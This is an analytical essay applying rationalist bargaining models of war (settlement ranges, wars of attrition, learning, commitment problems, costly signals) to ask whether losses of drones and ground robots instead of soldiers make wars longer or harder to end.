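# How machine-borne costs change bargaining over war termination

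## How bargaining ends wars and what casualties contribute

War termination is the end of organised fighting, whether by settlement, ceasefire, collapse or conquest. Many political scientists study it as a bargaining problem. Two sides want the same thing and fight over how much of it each gets, at a loss to both. They stop when both prefer some deal to carrying on. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter, 2004) treats the start, conduct and end of a war as a single bargaining process. Losses help make a side willing to accept a deal, and in most wars the losses that mattered most were human lives.

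Uncrewed systems, meaning vehicles and aircraft with no person aboard, complicate the link between battlefield losses and peace deals. In July 2026 Ukraine's 123rd brigade announced that an uncrewed boat had crossed to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea, and put ashore a ground robot armed with a machine gun. No Ukrainian soldier made the crossing, and PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* describes the landing as the first of its kind on record. Had Russian troops destroyed the robot on the beach, Ukraine would have lost some equipment but no soldiers. Whether such a loss pushes a government towards a deal depends on why casualties do, which bargaining theory helps explain.

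### Why some deal should beat a war

Most of this theory goes back to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that war wastes value. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and avoid the deaths and expense. This is true even of a side that expects to gain from the war, since it would gain more by getting the same outcome without fighting.

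In Fearon's illustration, two people divide $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Either can choose to fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30, and every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than a fight.

The general version uses a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. Let *p* be the chance that side A wins a war, and let *c*A and *c*B be what the war would cost each side. The chance *p* stands for capability, meaning what a side can achieve by fighting. A expects *p* − *c*A from war, so it accepts any share above that. B expects 1 − *p* − *c*B, and since B receives whatever A does not, B accepts any share for A below *p* + *c*B. The settlement range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to further fighting, therefore runs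 from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. (Fearon's own term is the bargaining range.)

Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and war would cost each side 0.2. A would accept no less than 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 of the territory, and B would let A have no more than 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Both sides prefer any deal between those limits to war. The width of the range, 0.4, equals the sum of the two costs because settling avoids those losses and leaves that value for the sides to divide.

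The costs in this formula are measured relative to the stakes. If two governments have little to gain from beating each other, *c*A and *c*B are large even when neither expects much damage. Losing the same vehicle therefore matters little in a war for national survival but is a real deterrent in a dispute over fishing rights, so no machine has a fixed *c* that can be determined from its price.

If a bargaining range always exists, why do wars happen? Fearon considers three explanations, of which private information has most shaped later work. Governments know things about their own armies and determination that the enemy does not, and they cannot credibly announce them because every government has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance.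 Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians supposed. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it meant to win.

A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later be able and tempted to break it. A rising power may offer generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep offering them once it is stronger. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks when its expected loss of power is large relative to its costs of war. It may do this even if it expects no future attack, because it would otherwise have to accept a worse peace later. The remaining explanation is that some prizes, such as the throne of Spain, cannot be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually pay each other off or link one issue to another.

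Fearon wrote about how wars begin. Explaining how they end requires asking which of these obstacles fighting removes, and private information is the clearest case. In an example where both costs are still 0.2, A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is only 0.3. A insists on more than 0.6 and B will concede no more than 0.5, so no deal is possible. Some months of battle then lower A's estimate of its chance to 0.7 and raise B's estimate of it to 0.5, which means B still thinks the war could go either way. A will now settle for anything above 0.5 and B will concede anything below 0.7, so an agreement is possible again.

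*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) argues that a war can end without either side believing it will be defeated, as long as their expectations come close enough together. In the model, two sides take turns making offers, and each rejected offer leads to a battle over one military objective. One side does not know how strong its opponent is. It learns from the opponent's offers, which may be bluffs, and from the battles, which cannot be faked but are noisy evidence because a strong army sometimes loses. It learns more from the offers and refusals than from the battles, so battlefield losses are only one source of information and perhaps not the best one. Slantchev also points out that most wars end in a negotiated settlement well short of military collapse, which is why bargaining models fit the subject.

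Fighting is much worse at solving commitment problems. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, notes that war solves them only when the damage leaves neither side likely to grow relative to the other, or when one side can no longer resist, and that it more often creates new ones.

### What a casualty does

The claim that casualties end wars can mean at least three things, and replacing soldiers with machines affects each differently. *Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay 2008), a study of battles and war termination, distinguishes explanations based on coercion from those based on information, and divides the latter into learning about strength and learning about will.

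The most familiar explanation of how casualties help end wars is coercion, in which a side that expects more losses finds further fighting less attractive. Strictly speaking, only future losses should count, because no settlement brings back the dead. Past losses matter because they help predict future ones or leave fewer people to absorb them. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) describes a current Ukrainian strategy based on this idea, which is to kill Russian soldiers faster and raise Russia's economic costs. The war is still going on, so this example illustrates the reasoning but doesn't yet show that it works.

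Losses can also show resolve, meaning how much a side will sacrifice for what is in dispute. A government that keeps fighting after heavy casualties does something a less determined government would avoid. Theorists call this a costly signal, and Ramsay observes that a country's willingness to spend money and lives on a war is informative whatever happens on the battlefield.

Finally, battles reveal capability. An army can fake good leadership and equipment on parade or in a communiqué, but not in combat. The two sides learn from who captured a position and how quickly, so the casualties themselves are almost incidental.

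Resolve and capability are easy to confuse because the same battle is evidence about both. The formal work distinguishes them; for example, Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, model a side that keeps its cost of fighting secret and a side that keeps its military strength secret as different cases.

In one version of an engagement, A defends a village with an infantry company of 120 soldiers, and B attacks and destroys the company. In another, A defends the village with a company of ground robots that fights exactly as well, and B destroys that company. Either way, A has lost the village and B has shown that it can break a defence of that strength, so the two defeats provide nearly the same evidence about capability.

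The two defeats impose very different costs on A. After the infantry defeat, A has 120 families to answer to, replacements to recruit and train, and the prospect of more such days. After the robot defeat, it has a bill and a gap in its stocks. As an invented example, say that either defeat lowers A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.55, but the infantry defeat raises A's expected cost of fighting on from 0.2 to 0.3, while the robot defeat raises it only to 0.22. A's floor then falls from 0.4 to 0.25 in the infantry case and to 0.33 in the robot case. Both defeats move A towards a deal, but the lower chance of winning accounts for 0.05 of the 0.07 fall in the robot case, whereas the higher cost accounts for 0.10 of the 0.15 fall in the infantry case.

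B also learns less about A's resolve when A loses robots instead of soldiers. If A loses a company of soldiers and sends another, B can infer that A cares a good deal about the village. B can infer little if the companies are robots, because a government that barely cared might also have sent another. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, writes that automated forces "literally have no skin in the game" and that an enemy cannot tell whether a government uses them because they work best or because it is unwilling to suffer.

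Gartzke reaches the same result using an old episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight a war simulated by computer, and citizens listed as casualties report to booths for execution. Such a war could show which planet is willing to bear more losses, but it would reveal nothing about real military strength. Battles between robot armies instead show who is stronger but reveal little about resolve, unless the machines are expensive relative to the stakes. Gartzke calls the destruction of equipment that stands in for people a "bounded loss", and adds that both sides can probably estimate its value in advance, and if so, they could have bargained over it without fighting.

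Gartzke and Lindsay reason from bargaining theory, and neither has a set of finished robot wars to test the conclusion against. There are also two reasons to be cautious about it. First, the governments in these models are single actors who feel all their country's losses. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms, though he thought such cases very important in practice. A leader of that sort might mind losing a scarce and expensive robot company more than a company of conscripts, and machine losses would then be a stronger reason to settle than human ones. Second, what a battle reveals about capability may soon be out of date. The loser of a robot battle can rearm, as Gartzke says, with more machines and possibly better ones, so a defeat could be poor evidence of how that side would fight a few months later. Trained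 soldiers usually take longer to replace.

### What remains costly

A machine-borne cost is a wartime loss of uncrewed equipment rather than people. The owner loses money, materials, production time and fighting power. A destroyed drone cannot be used in later fighting, so machine losses can lower the owner's chance of winning (*p*) as well as raise its cost of fighting (*c*).

How much the loss of money and materials matters depends on whether factories can replace what is lost. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes Ukraine's drone force as resting on expendable systems and high-volume production. Such an army expects to lose machines and budgets for it. Losses would hurt it if they outpaced production or reached the production lines themselves. Gartzke expects military power to depend increasingly on factories as armies automate, and notes that a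 society stripped of its industry and infrastructure suffers badly even if nobody dies.

People still have to launch, steer, repair and supply the machines, and an operator a few kilometres behind the line is a target like any other soldier. Lindsay argues that military AI makes people more important, because easier prediction raises the value of the human judgement that has to go with it. He cites Ukraine as a war in which both sides use drones for attrition and the contest of endurance has, if anything, got worse.

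Civilians also remain within reach of attack. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the number of ballistic missiles Russia fired at Ukraine rose by more than 700 percent between 2023 and 2025, and that Ukraine has intercepted only 10.2 percent of those fired in 2026. CSIS argues that this puts growing pressure on Ukraine's president to find a way out of the war. No settlement has yet tested that claim, but the pressure does not depend on whether soldiers or machines hold the trenches.

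Territory is a slightly different case because it is often what the war is being fought over, not a cost of fighting. If B captures a village from A, A has lost the village whether soldiers or robots were defending it. A government that has automated its whole front line can therefore still lose the war by losing territory, and can know that it is losing.

### Remote control, autonomy and which side has the machines

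Uncrewed systems differ in how much a person decides. Under remote control, a person steers the machine and chooses when it fires. Such systems date back at least to 1940, when the German army fielded the Goliath, a remotely controlled tracked mine. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as military robots controlled by AI algorithms. It examines whether they make governments more willing to use force, so it covers the decision to start fighting but not the separate decision to stop.

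Nobody aboard dies when a drone is lost, whether it is remotely piloted or autonomous. Autonomy does reduce the number of operators a given force needs, which eases one of the remaining burdens on people. It may also change what the two sides can learn from a battle. Lindsay expects encounters between automated forces to be chaotic and hard to predict, which would make any single result a weaker guide to the next. But if every robot in an army runs the same software, a defeat that exposes a flaw is evidence about all of them until someone fixes it. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

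It matters more whether one side or both have replaced soldiers with machines. Gartzke separates the two scenarios. In one-sided substitution, a technological power uses machines to fight people, as the United States has done with drones in Pakistan and Yemen. Only that power's costs fall, while its opponent still loses lives and shows resolve by losing them. In two-sided substitution, both armies send machines, so both *c*A and *c*B fall, which narrows the settlement range from both ends. Ukraine is closer to two-sided substitution, but only partly, because soldiers on both sides are still dying in large numbers.

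No war has yet been fought in which both sides fully replaced their soldiers with machines. Gartzke imagines one in which A's robots wipe out B's. B has no army left in the field, but its people are unharmed and it has not agreed to anything. B may concede if the stakes are modest, but otherwise it can refuse and start rebuilding. A would then have to offer better terms or attack something other than robots.

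## Models of fighting when losses are cheap

When machines take the losses instead of soldiers, a government loses less in each month of war. How much longer it fights depends on what keeps the war going. The sides may disagree about who would win, each may be waiting for the other to give up, or one may expect the other to break any deal they sign. In the simplest model of each situation, smaller losses make a settlement harder to reach, but this result depends on assumptions that may not hold in a war between machines.

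The models of disagreement and endurance concern how wars end, but most commitment models concern how wars start, so applying them to an ending takes an extra step. All of these models include a cost of fighting, but none represents machines, so everything below about machines is inferred from what happens when that cost falls.

### Disagreement about who will win

The settlement range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B when both sides agree on *p*, A's chance of winning. Suppose they don't agree. Let *p*A be A's own estimate of its chance and *p*B be B's estimate of A's chance. A turns down any share below *p*A − *c*A, and B refuses to leave A more than *p*B + *c*B. A deal exists only if A's floor is no higher than B's ceiling, which means

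*p*A − *p*B ≤ *c*A + *c*B.

The two sides can settle only if their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by no more than their combined costs of fighting. Say A puts its chance at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. If war would cost each side 0.15 of the prize, A wants at least 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can settle. If war would cost each side only 0.05, A wants at least 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.55. The estimates are the same in both cases, but at the lower cost the war can't end in a settlement until the gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1.

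If only A automates, its cost falls to 0.05 while B's stays at 0.15, so the two costs total exactly 0.2. Only one deal remains possible, and it gives A 0.65. A will now accept nothing less than that share, which was the most it could have got before automating.

How much longer the war lasts depends on how fast fighting brings the two sides' estimates together. In an invented example, the estimates start 0.4 apart and the gap halves every six months. Combined costs of 0.2 allow a deal after six months, while combined costs of 0.02 allow one only after about 26 months. But if machine battles are frequent and easy to interpret, so that the gap halves every two months, a deal becomes possible in just under nine months even with costs of 0.02. Faster learning can therefore offset most of the delay caused by lower costs.

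The costs in the condition cover all the fighting still to come, not just one battle or one month. If robots cut the monthly cost to a tenth but a fight to the finish would take twice as long, the total cost falls to a fifth. Automation therefore reduces *c* by less than one would expect from the price of the machines.

A more serious objection is that the condition assumes each side's estimate changes only through battle. A careful government would also ask why the enemy was refusing its offers. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, describes this kind of over-optimism as a failure of full rationality, and notes that fully rational bargainers would learn from each other's behaviour in negotiations and settle quickly. The disagreement condition best fits governments that are overconfident or that dismiss every enemy statement as a bluff.

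### Waiting for the other side to quit

*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) shows that costly fighting can also occur when neither state has private information. The simplest case is a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer losses for as long as they continue and the first to give up loses the prize.

In the model, two sides fight over a prize worth *v* to each, and each pays *c* a month while the war lasts. They cannot split the prize, neither can win outright, both have unlimited funds, and both value money next year as much as money today. The game has asymmetric equilibria, in which one side quits at once because it expects the other never to quit, and a symmetric one, in which each side quits at random at the same constant rate.

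To find that rate, suppose B quits with a small probability *h* each month. A wins *v* if B quits, so staying in for the month brings A an expected gain of *hv* at a cost of *c*. If *hv* were larger than *c*, A would never quit, and if it were smaller, A would quit immediately. A is willing to do either only when *hv* = *c*, which gives *h* = *c*/*v*. The same reasoning applies to B. Since either side's exit ends the war, wars end at a rate of 2*c*/*v* and last *v*/(2*c*) months on average. Each side bears a cost of *c* a month, so its expected total cost is *v*/2.

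If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 1 a month, each side quits with a probability of 1 percent a month and the average war lasts 50 months. If machines cut the cost to 0.1, the average war lasts 500 months. In both cases each side expects to spend 50, which is all that an even chance at the prize is worth. Lower monthly costs don't reduce total spending in this model because a side that spends less each month will keep fighting for a smaller chance that the enemy quits, and in equilibrium the enemy's chance of quitting falls to that level.

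This holds only for costs that the two governments take into account. If the war also did one unit of harm a month to a neighbouring country that neither government cared about, that country's expected harm would rise from 50 units to 500.

Spending is the only part of the model that depends on calendar time, so cutting the monthly cost to a tenth is the same as changing the unit of time from one month to ten. Wars will also last ten times as long in more complicated versions if nothing else in them depends on calendar time, but in real wars many other things do. Fearon and Jin put the longest interstate war since the Second World War at about ten years and the median at 3.4 months, so the model's 500 months, nearly 42 years, should not be read as a forecast.

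Finite stocks change the result. If both sides know that A will run out of machines first, A should give up immediately. B has no reason to quit shortly before A runs out, so A has no reason to fight through those last months. B then has no reason to quit in the months before them either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first day. A long war of attrition therefore requires doubt about whose stocks will last longer. How long stocks last depends on production as much as on price. An army with 12,000 robots that loses 3,000 a month and builds 2,000 runs out in a year. If it builds 2,750 a month, it lasts four years, and if it builds 3,000, it never runs out.

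The chance of outright victory also affects how long wars last. Suppose each side has a 0.2 percent chance of winning the war by force in any month. For a prize of 100, that chance is worth 0.2 a month. When fighting costs 1 a month, the chance of victory alone doesn't justify staying in, and the average war still lasts 50 months, with about a fifth of wars ending by force. When fighting costs 0.1 a month, staying in is worth more than it costs whatever the enemy does, so neither side ever concedes. The average war then lasts 250 months and always ends in conquest, though each side expects to spend only 25, compared with 50 when fighting costs 1 a month.

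The model gives a strange result when only one side automates. Suppose A's cost falls to 0.1 a month while B's stays at 1, and outright victory is again ruled out. Each side has to quit at a rate that leaves its enemy indifferent between quitting and fighting on, so each side's rate depends on the other's cost. A quits at a rate of 1 percent a month and B at 0.1 percent. A therefore loses about ten times out of eleven despite its lower cost, which hardly anyone would predict of a real war.

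Models in which a few governments never yield give a more sensible answer. In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado supposes each side has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning it fights for a motive such as vengeance and refuses every compromise. An ordinary government can imitate an obstinate one by fighting on. In the model's only equilibrium, the weaker side, which suffers higher costs and is less likely to win by force, may concede at the start. If it doesn't, a war of attrition follows.

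In a simplified version with the numbers above, each side has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, meaning that it will never yield. An ordinary A would quit ten times as fast as an ordinary B, so each month of staying in is much stronger evidence of obstinacy for A than for B. B's reputation for obstinacy can keep pace with A's only if most ordinary governments in B's position drop out at the start. In equilibrium B therefore concedes at the outset about 98 percent of the time, and A, the side with the cheap machines, usually gets its way without a war.

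Ramos-Mercado finds that in the few wars that do break out, the stronger side concedes faster than the weaker one, and cites the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan as cases in which a weak side got its way without a clear military victory. This is at least a reason to doubt that one-sided automation guarantees success against an enemy who has already decided to fight.

If both sides automate equally, neither gains the reputational advantage that leads to an early concession, and the war again lasts ten times as long. In Ramos-Mercado's model, concessions come more slowly when the sides are more alike, and an early one is less likely. Ceasefires in the model also delay agreement, because they spare both sides the costs that would have pushed them to concede. The model assumes that fighting costs each side more than its chance of outright victory is worth. Very cheap machines would make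 that assumption false, as in the example where neither side ever quits.

The strange result also disappears if each government knows its own monthly cost but not its enemy's. Governments with lower costs can then hold out longer and tend to win. Dividing every possible cost by ten would still make the war last ten times as long, for the reason about units of time given above. But a government that expected losses to hurt its enemy might now be wrong for years, since a robot army's persistence is weak evidence that its owner cares about the outcome.

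### Learning from battles and offers

The models so far assume how fast the estimates converge. In Slantchev's model, the sides fight battles over military objectives and trade offers between battles, and the speed depends on what they learn. A doesn't know whether B is weak, moderately strong or very strong, where strength is B's chance of winning each battle. Fighting is useful only while A learns from it, so the war usually stops before either side has taken every objective and won outright. It stops sooner when the possible types of B are nearly equal in strength, because A has little to learn.

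An example from Slantchev's 2006 correction of the model shows how much A can learn from one battle. There are ten objectives, and A has already ruled out a weak B. A wins each battle with probability 0.75 if B is moderately strong and 0.15 if B is very strong. A initially puts the chance that B is very strong at 10 percent. A single defeat raises that figure to 27 percent, and a single victory lowers it to 2 percent. Battles alone never make A certain, but A can become certain by proposing terms that only a moderately strong B would accept, because a refusal then shows that B is very strong.

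The original 2003 article also claimed that a moderately strong B would reveal its strength by making a reasonable counteroffer, while a very strong B would make an impossible demand. The proof contained an error about what A would conclude. If only a moderately strong B makes reasonable offers, then A, on receiving one, knows that B isn't very strong and will hold out for better terms. A patient B therefore does better to make an impossible demand whatever its strength. When A holds six of the ten objectives in the example, a moderately strong B expects 0.56 of the prize from an impossible demand and 0.26 from a reasonable offer.

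Slantchev argues that the original conclusions still hold, including that offers reveal more than battles. That seems right, but under the correction, A can no longer learn anything from B's own proposals when both sides are patient. A has to learn from battles and from B's answers to A's offers.

In the corrected model, cheap battles have much the same effect as patience. A weighs the better terms it might get from a tough offer against the cost of another battle if B refuses. That cost is lower when the battle is cheap or when A cares less about delay. Slantchev finds that more patient sides take longer to settle, so cheaper battles should also delay settlement. If machine battles also reveal capability quickly, that would tend to speed settlement, because A is unsure only about capability in this model, not about resolve. The model keeps B's strength constant throughout the war, but Slantchev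 accepts that innovation during a war can change it, as rearming with better machines would, and that this may make the war longer or shorter.

Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) treats doubts about strength and doubts about cost separately. As Fearon and Jin describe the model, an uninformed side makes a series of offers between battles, and each refusal makes it more willing to raise its offer. Weaker opponents accept earlier, so the offers sort the weak from the strong, a process economists call screening. If the only doubt is about the opponent's cost of fighting, and there is time for enough offers, the sides settle before any battle. If the doubt is about military strength, they may have to fight at least once. On that account, a robot war that soon showed which side was stronger would remove the harder obstacle to a settlement.

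Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's earlier model, published in 2002, gives stocks a larger role. Slantchev explains that each battle in the model uses up limited resources and can shift the military advantage. If an attacker has underestimated the defender, the defender may fight simply to show that it need not concede so much. Filson and Werner solved the model for a case where the sides had enough resources for only two battles, so it is a poor guide to armies whose factories replace losses as they occur. Slantchev also criticises the model for letting only the uninformed side make offers.

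Fearon and Jin compare how long a war can last when one side is unsure of its opponent's costs and when it is unsure of its opponent's strength. In one of their examples, the uninformed side makes an offer every month. If it is unsure only about costs, the war lasts two months on average and three at most. If it makes an offer every day, the war lasts three days at most. The side making the offers can't stop itself from improving them, and its opponent knows this and waits. Even a small doubt about strength makes wars longer. If a strong opponent would win a fight to the finish 51 percent of the time and a weak one 49 percent, wars with monthly offers last more than four months on average and can last nine.

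Their explanation is that a generous offer becomes dangerous when strength is in doubt. If a weak opponent accepts it, the side that made the offer has paid more than it would have lost by fighting. Offers therefore rise slowly. When the uninformed side starts out fairly confident that its opponent is weak, the possible length of the war depends on

*T* = ln(1/*S*) / (*ρ* + *λ*).

Here *S* is the value that peace with a weak opponent would save, divided by the gap between the terms that strong and weak opponents would demand. *ρ* is the discount rate, which measures impatience, and *λ* is the rate at which a war with a weak opponent would end in outright victory. Even with very rapid offers, the war can last up to 2*T* if surviving a battle is no evidence of strength, and up to *T* if it is. If *S* is 1 or more, the delay disappears.

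Cheaper fighting lowers *S*, because peace then saves less. If the discount rate is 5 percent a year and outright victory takes a year of war on average, lowering *S* from 0.5 to 0.05 raises *T* from about 8 months to about 34. Most wars in that example would end in outright victory long before the limit *T*, so cheaper fighting again produces more conquest as well as more delay.

If machine battles reveal each side's capability quickly but its resolve slowly, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the costs of fighting. In Fearon and Jin's model, this kind of uncertainty delays peace only briefly. That result, the most hopeful in the literature for wars between machines, depends on one side making rapid offers and being unable to stop itself from improving them.

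Langlois and Langlois, in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011), reach nearly the opposite conclusion after changing the timing of offers. In most models the sides take turns, and a side that refuses an offer must wait a fixed time for the next one. Langlois and Langlois let both sides make or accept offers at any time, which gives each side less reason to accept now instead of later. The rivals stick to extreme demands and fight on, each hoping the other will give in, and they make no real attempt to narrow their differences until much of the war is over. Their uncertainty falls over time, but they don't use what they learn to bargain.

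This model leaves out uncertainty about capabilities. That limits it as an objection to Slantchev, whose model is almost entirely about that uncertainty, but it also makes the model a closer match for a robot war in which both sides soon know who is stronger and neither knows how much the other will bear. Such a war could be very short or very long, depending on how its leaders bargain. Fearon and Jin's reading of history favours a long war. They report that governments and rebels tend to keep incompatible war aims for long periods and then shift suddenly to serious talks, and that they rarely trade steadily improving offers.

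A government may also be unsure how much its enemy wants to conquer it. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines this kind of doubt. When there is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, such doubt has the same effect as doubt about the chance of victory. When the sides bargain while fighting, the effects differ, and the different types of opponent never fully reveal themselves. If a robot army wins a battle, that shows it can take ground, but not how much ground its government wants.

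### Deals that one side will later break

Most of these models assume that a side honours an offer once its opponent has accepted it. Fearon and Jin also solve a version without that assumption. In that version, a weak opponent has good reason to refuse a moderate offer, because accepting would reveal its weakness and the other side could then resume the war to get more. If both sides expect this, serious offers stop. The uninformed side fights on and learns about its opponent only by seeing that it is still there. Eventually the uninformed side becomes pessimistic enough to offer terms that even a strong opponent would accept.

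How long that takes depends on how much faster a weak army collapses than a strong one. Suppose the uninformed side initially puts the odds that its opponent is weak at 9 to 1, and will make the generous offer once those odds fall to even. The wait is about 2.2 years if a weak army's yearly rate of collapse is 1 higher than a strong army's, and nearly nine years if it is only 0.25 higher. Quick replacement of machines could keep a weak army in the field almost as long as a strong one, making survival poor evidence of strength. Cheap fighting adds to the delay because it lowers the odds at which the generous offer becomes worthwhile.

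A rising power's promise can fail even when both sides know each other's strength perfectly. Suppose A's chance of winning is *p* today and will rise by Δ after a few months of peace. Once it is stronger, A will accept no less than *p* + Δ − *c*A, so the most B can count on is 1 − *p* − Δ + *c*A. By fighting today, B expects 1 − *p* − *c*B. Fighting is better for B whenever

Δ > *c*A + *c*B.

The right-hand side is the surplus that peace saves, the same threshold as in the disagreement condition. If each side loses 0.15 by fighting, B will accept a shift of 0.2 in A's favour because A could still offer it enough. If each side loses only 0.05, the same shift makes B fight. Smaller changes in power can therefore block a deal when fighting destroys less. The derivation assumes that a war fought now settles the dispute permanently. It also ignores anything A could hand over before the shift,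 and a slow shift would give A time to hand over more.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts of power explain several conflicts that theorists had treated separately, including preventive war against a rising enemy, pre-emptive attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and failed bargaining over something that itself confers power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. He also describes a different mechanism, in which a state compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. Cheap machines could lower both costs, so their effect on that comparison is unclear.

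An army that quickly rebuilds its machines could create such a shift in the middle of a war, though this is an inference, since none of these models includes a robot factory. Suppose B has just destroyed most of A's ground robots, reducing A's chance of winning to 0.4, and A proposes a ceasefire. B expects A's factories to replace the robots within six months and raise its chance back to 0.6. If fighting costs each side 0.05, B does better to reject the ceasefire and keep fighting, even if A sincerely promises not to demand new terms later. Had B destroyed an army of trained soldiers instead, A would probably have needed longer to recover, and might have been able to offer B enough to stop.

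The argument depends on three conditions. First, A must rebuild faster than B, because equal growth on both sides can leave the chance of winning unchanged. Second, a ceasefire must help A more than continued fighting would. If A's factories are out of reach and work as well in wartime as in peace, B can only keep destroying machines as they arrive. Third, B must be able to turn its temporary lead into something lasting, such as captured territory or wrecked factories. Leventoğlu and Slantchev, who study wars against rising powers, start from the principle that ending a war must involve resolving its cause. If the cause is the production line that will replace A's robots, destroying another batch of them doesn't resolve it.

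Fast rebuilding could even reduce the temptation to keep fighting. If every advantage disappears within months, the side that is ahead has less to gain from pressing its lead, unless it can win the war before the enemy recovers. The risk of continued fighting looks greatest when the enemy can recover quickly enough to make a ceasefire dangerous but slowly enough to leave time for a decisive attack.

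The way wars have ended is another reason not to rely too heavily on this mechanism. Fearon and Jin point out that if shifting power were the only obstacle to peace, wars would be fought to the finish, yet many end in a negotiated settlement, so something usually makes promises credible enough. They suggest that outsiders can guarantee and enforce a deal when the obstacle is fear of a later change in bargaining power, and supply better military analysis when the obstacle is mutual optimism. If armies can rebuild quickly, a guarantor would need to monitor the factories as well as the front line.

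## Signalling models: can losing machines show resolve?

A government can't prove its resolve just by announcing it, so signalling models describe what a determined government can do that a less determined one would not copy. Political scientists built these models for crises, in which one state threatens another before any fighting, so they and most of the evidence about them concern whether threats work and whether wars start. Applying them to war termination requires some extra assumptions.

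### What stops a bluffer

Most of this work starts from a distinction in Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A sunk-cost signal, such as mobilising troops, has a cost that the sender bears whatever happens next. A tying-hands signal is costly only if the sender later backs down. A leader who promises on television to defend an ally is tying their hands, because voters may punish a broken promise.

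Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives an example of how a sunk cost can deter bluffing. A challenger gains 10 if it escalates and the defender gives way, loses 10 if it escalates and then backs down, and gets 0 if it does nothing. If the defender resists, a tough challenger will fight and a weak one will back down. If escalating costs a weak challenger 11, it ends up worse off than doing nothing even when its bluff works, since 10 − 11 = −1. Weak challengers therefore don't escalate, and the defender can conclude that any challenger that does is tough.

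If escalating costs a weak challenger only 7, a successful bluff is worth 3 and some weak challengers try it. The defender has to resist sometimes to discourage them. Unless it already thinks the challenger is very probably tough, it resists 15 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when escalation is free. When escalation costs 1, it resists 45 percent of the time, so a signal with a very low cost is barely better than none.

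A bluffer will not copy a signal that costs at least as much as the bluffer would gain if the target believed it and gave way. Slantchev's *Military Threats* restates Fearon's sunk-cost model with a range of possible senders who value the prize differently. The bluffer hardest to deter values the prize almost enough to fight for it. If the target is sure to give way once convinced, the signal must therefore cost as much as the prize is worth to the least determined sender that would really fight. If the target might resist anyway, bluffing is less attractive and the signal can cost less. Spending more than necessary would be wasteful and spending less would leave the target in doubt, so every sender either spends exactly the required amount or stays silent.

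Tying hands changes a leader's later decision to fight, but sinking costs does not, because the money is gone either way. Suppose a leader has an even chance of winning a prize worth 0.5 in a war that would cost 0.4. War is worth 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 and backing down is worth 0, so the leader would back down. After a public pledge that carries a penalty of 0.2 if broken, backing down is worth −0.2 and the leader would rather fight. Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Nobody in his models bluffs with either kind of signal, which he treats as a puzzle because some real leaders do bluff.

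### Troops, tripwires and drone fleets

Few military moves serve as only one kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops uses up money that can't be recovered and also makes war more attractive by raising the chance of winning. If the prize is worth 0.7 and war costs 0.4, raising the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the value of fighting from −0.05 to 0.09. A state that would have backed down is now willing to fight, so mobilising has tied its hands without any public pledge. Bluffing is possible in this model, so a target can't be sure whether the troops at its border are there to fight.

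In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two more types of cost. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Quek estimates that keeping American nuclear weapons at one base in Europe costs about $260 million a year. The sender pays reducible costs at once but partly recovers them if it carries out its threat. A state that buys shells during a crisis has fewer to buy if war comes, so mobilisation involves reducible costs too.

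A tripwire force is a body of troops stationed where an attack would fall but too small to stop it. The economist Thomas Schelling described the American garrison in Cold War Berlin this way in 1966. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have held the city, but their deaths would have left the United States no graceful way to stay out of a war. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, count a tripwire as a sunk-cost signal, because the state pays to keep the troops there and accepts the risk to their lives whatever happens, and also as a tying-hands signal, because their deaths would push the public towards war.

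It is far from certain that deaths have this effect. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) lists cases where they didn't. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, and it did not retaliate when German attacks on its destroyers killed 126 people in 1941. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have deterred nothing. The article argues that a substantial American force deterred North Korea in 1949 but a small one failed to in 1950. It concludes that troops deter an attack when there are enough of them to change the local balance of power.

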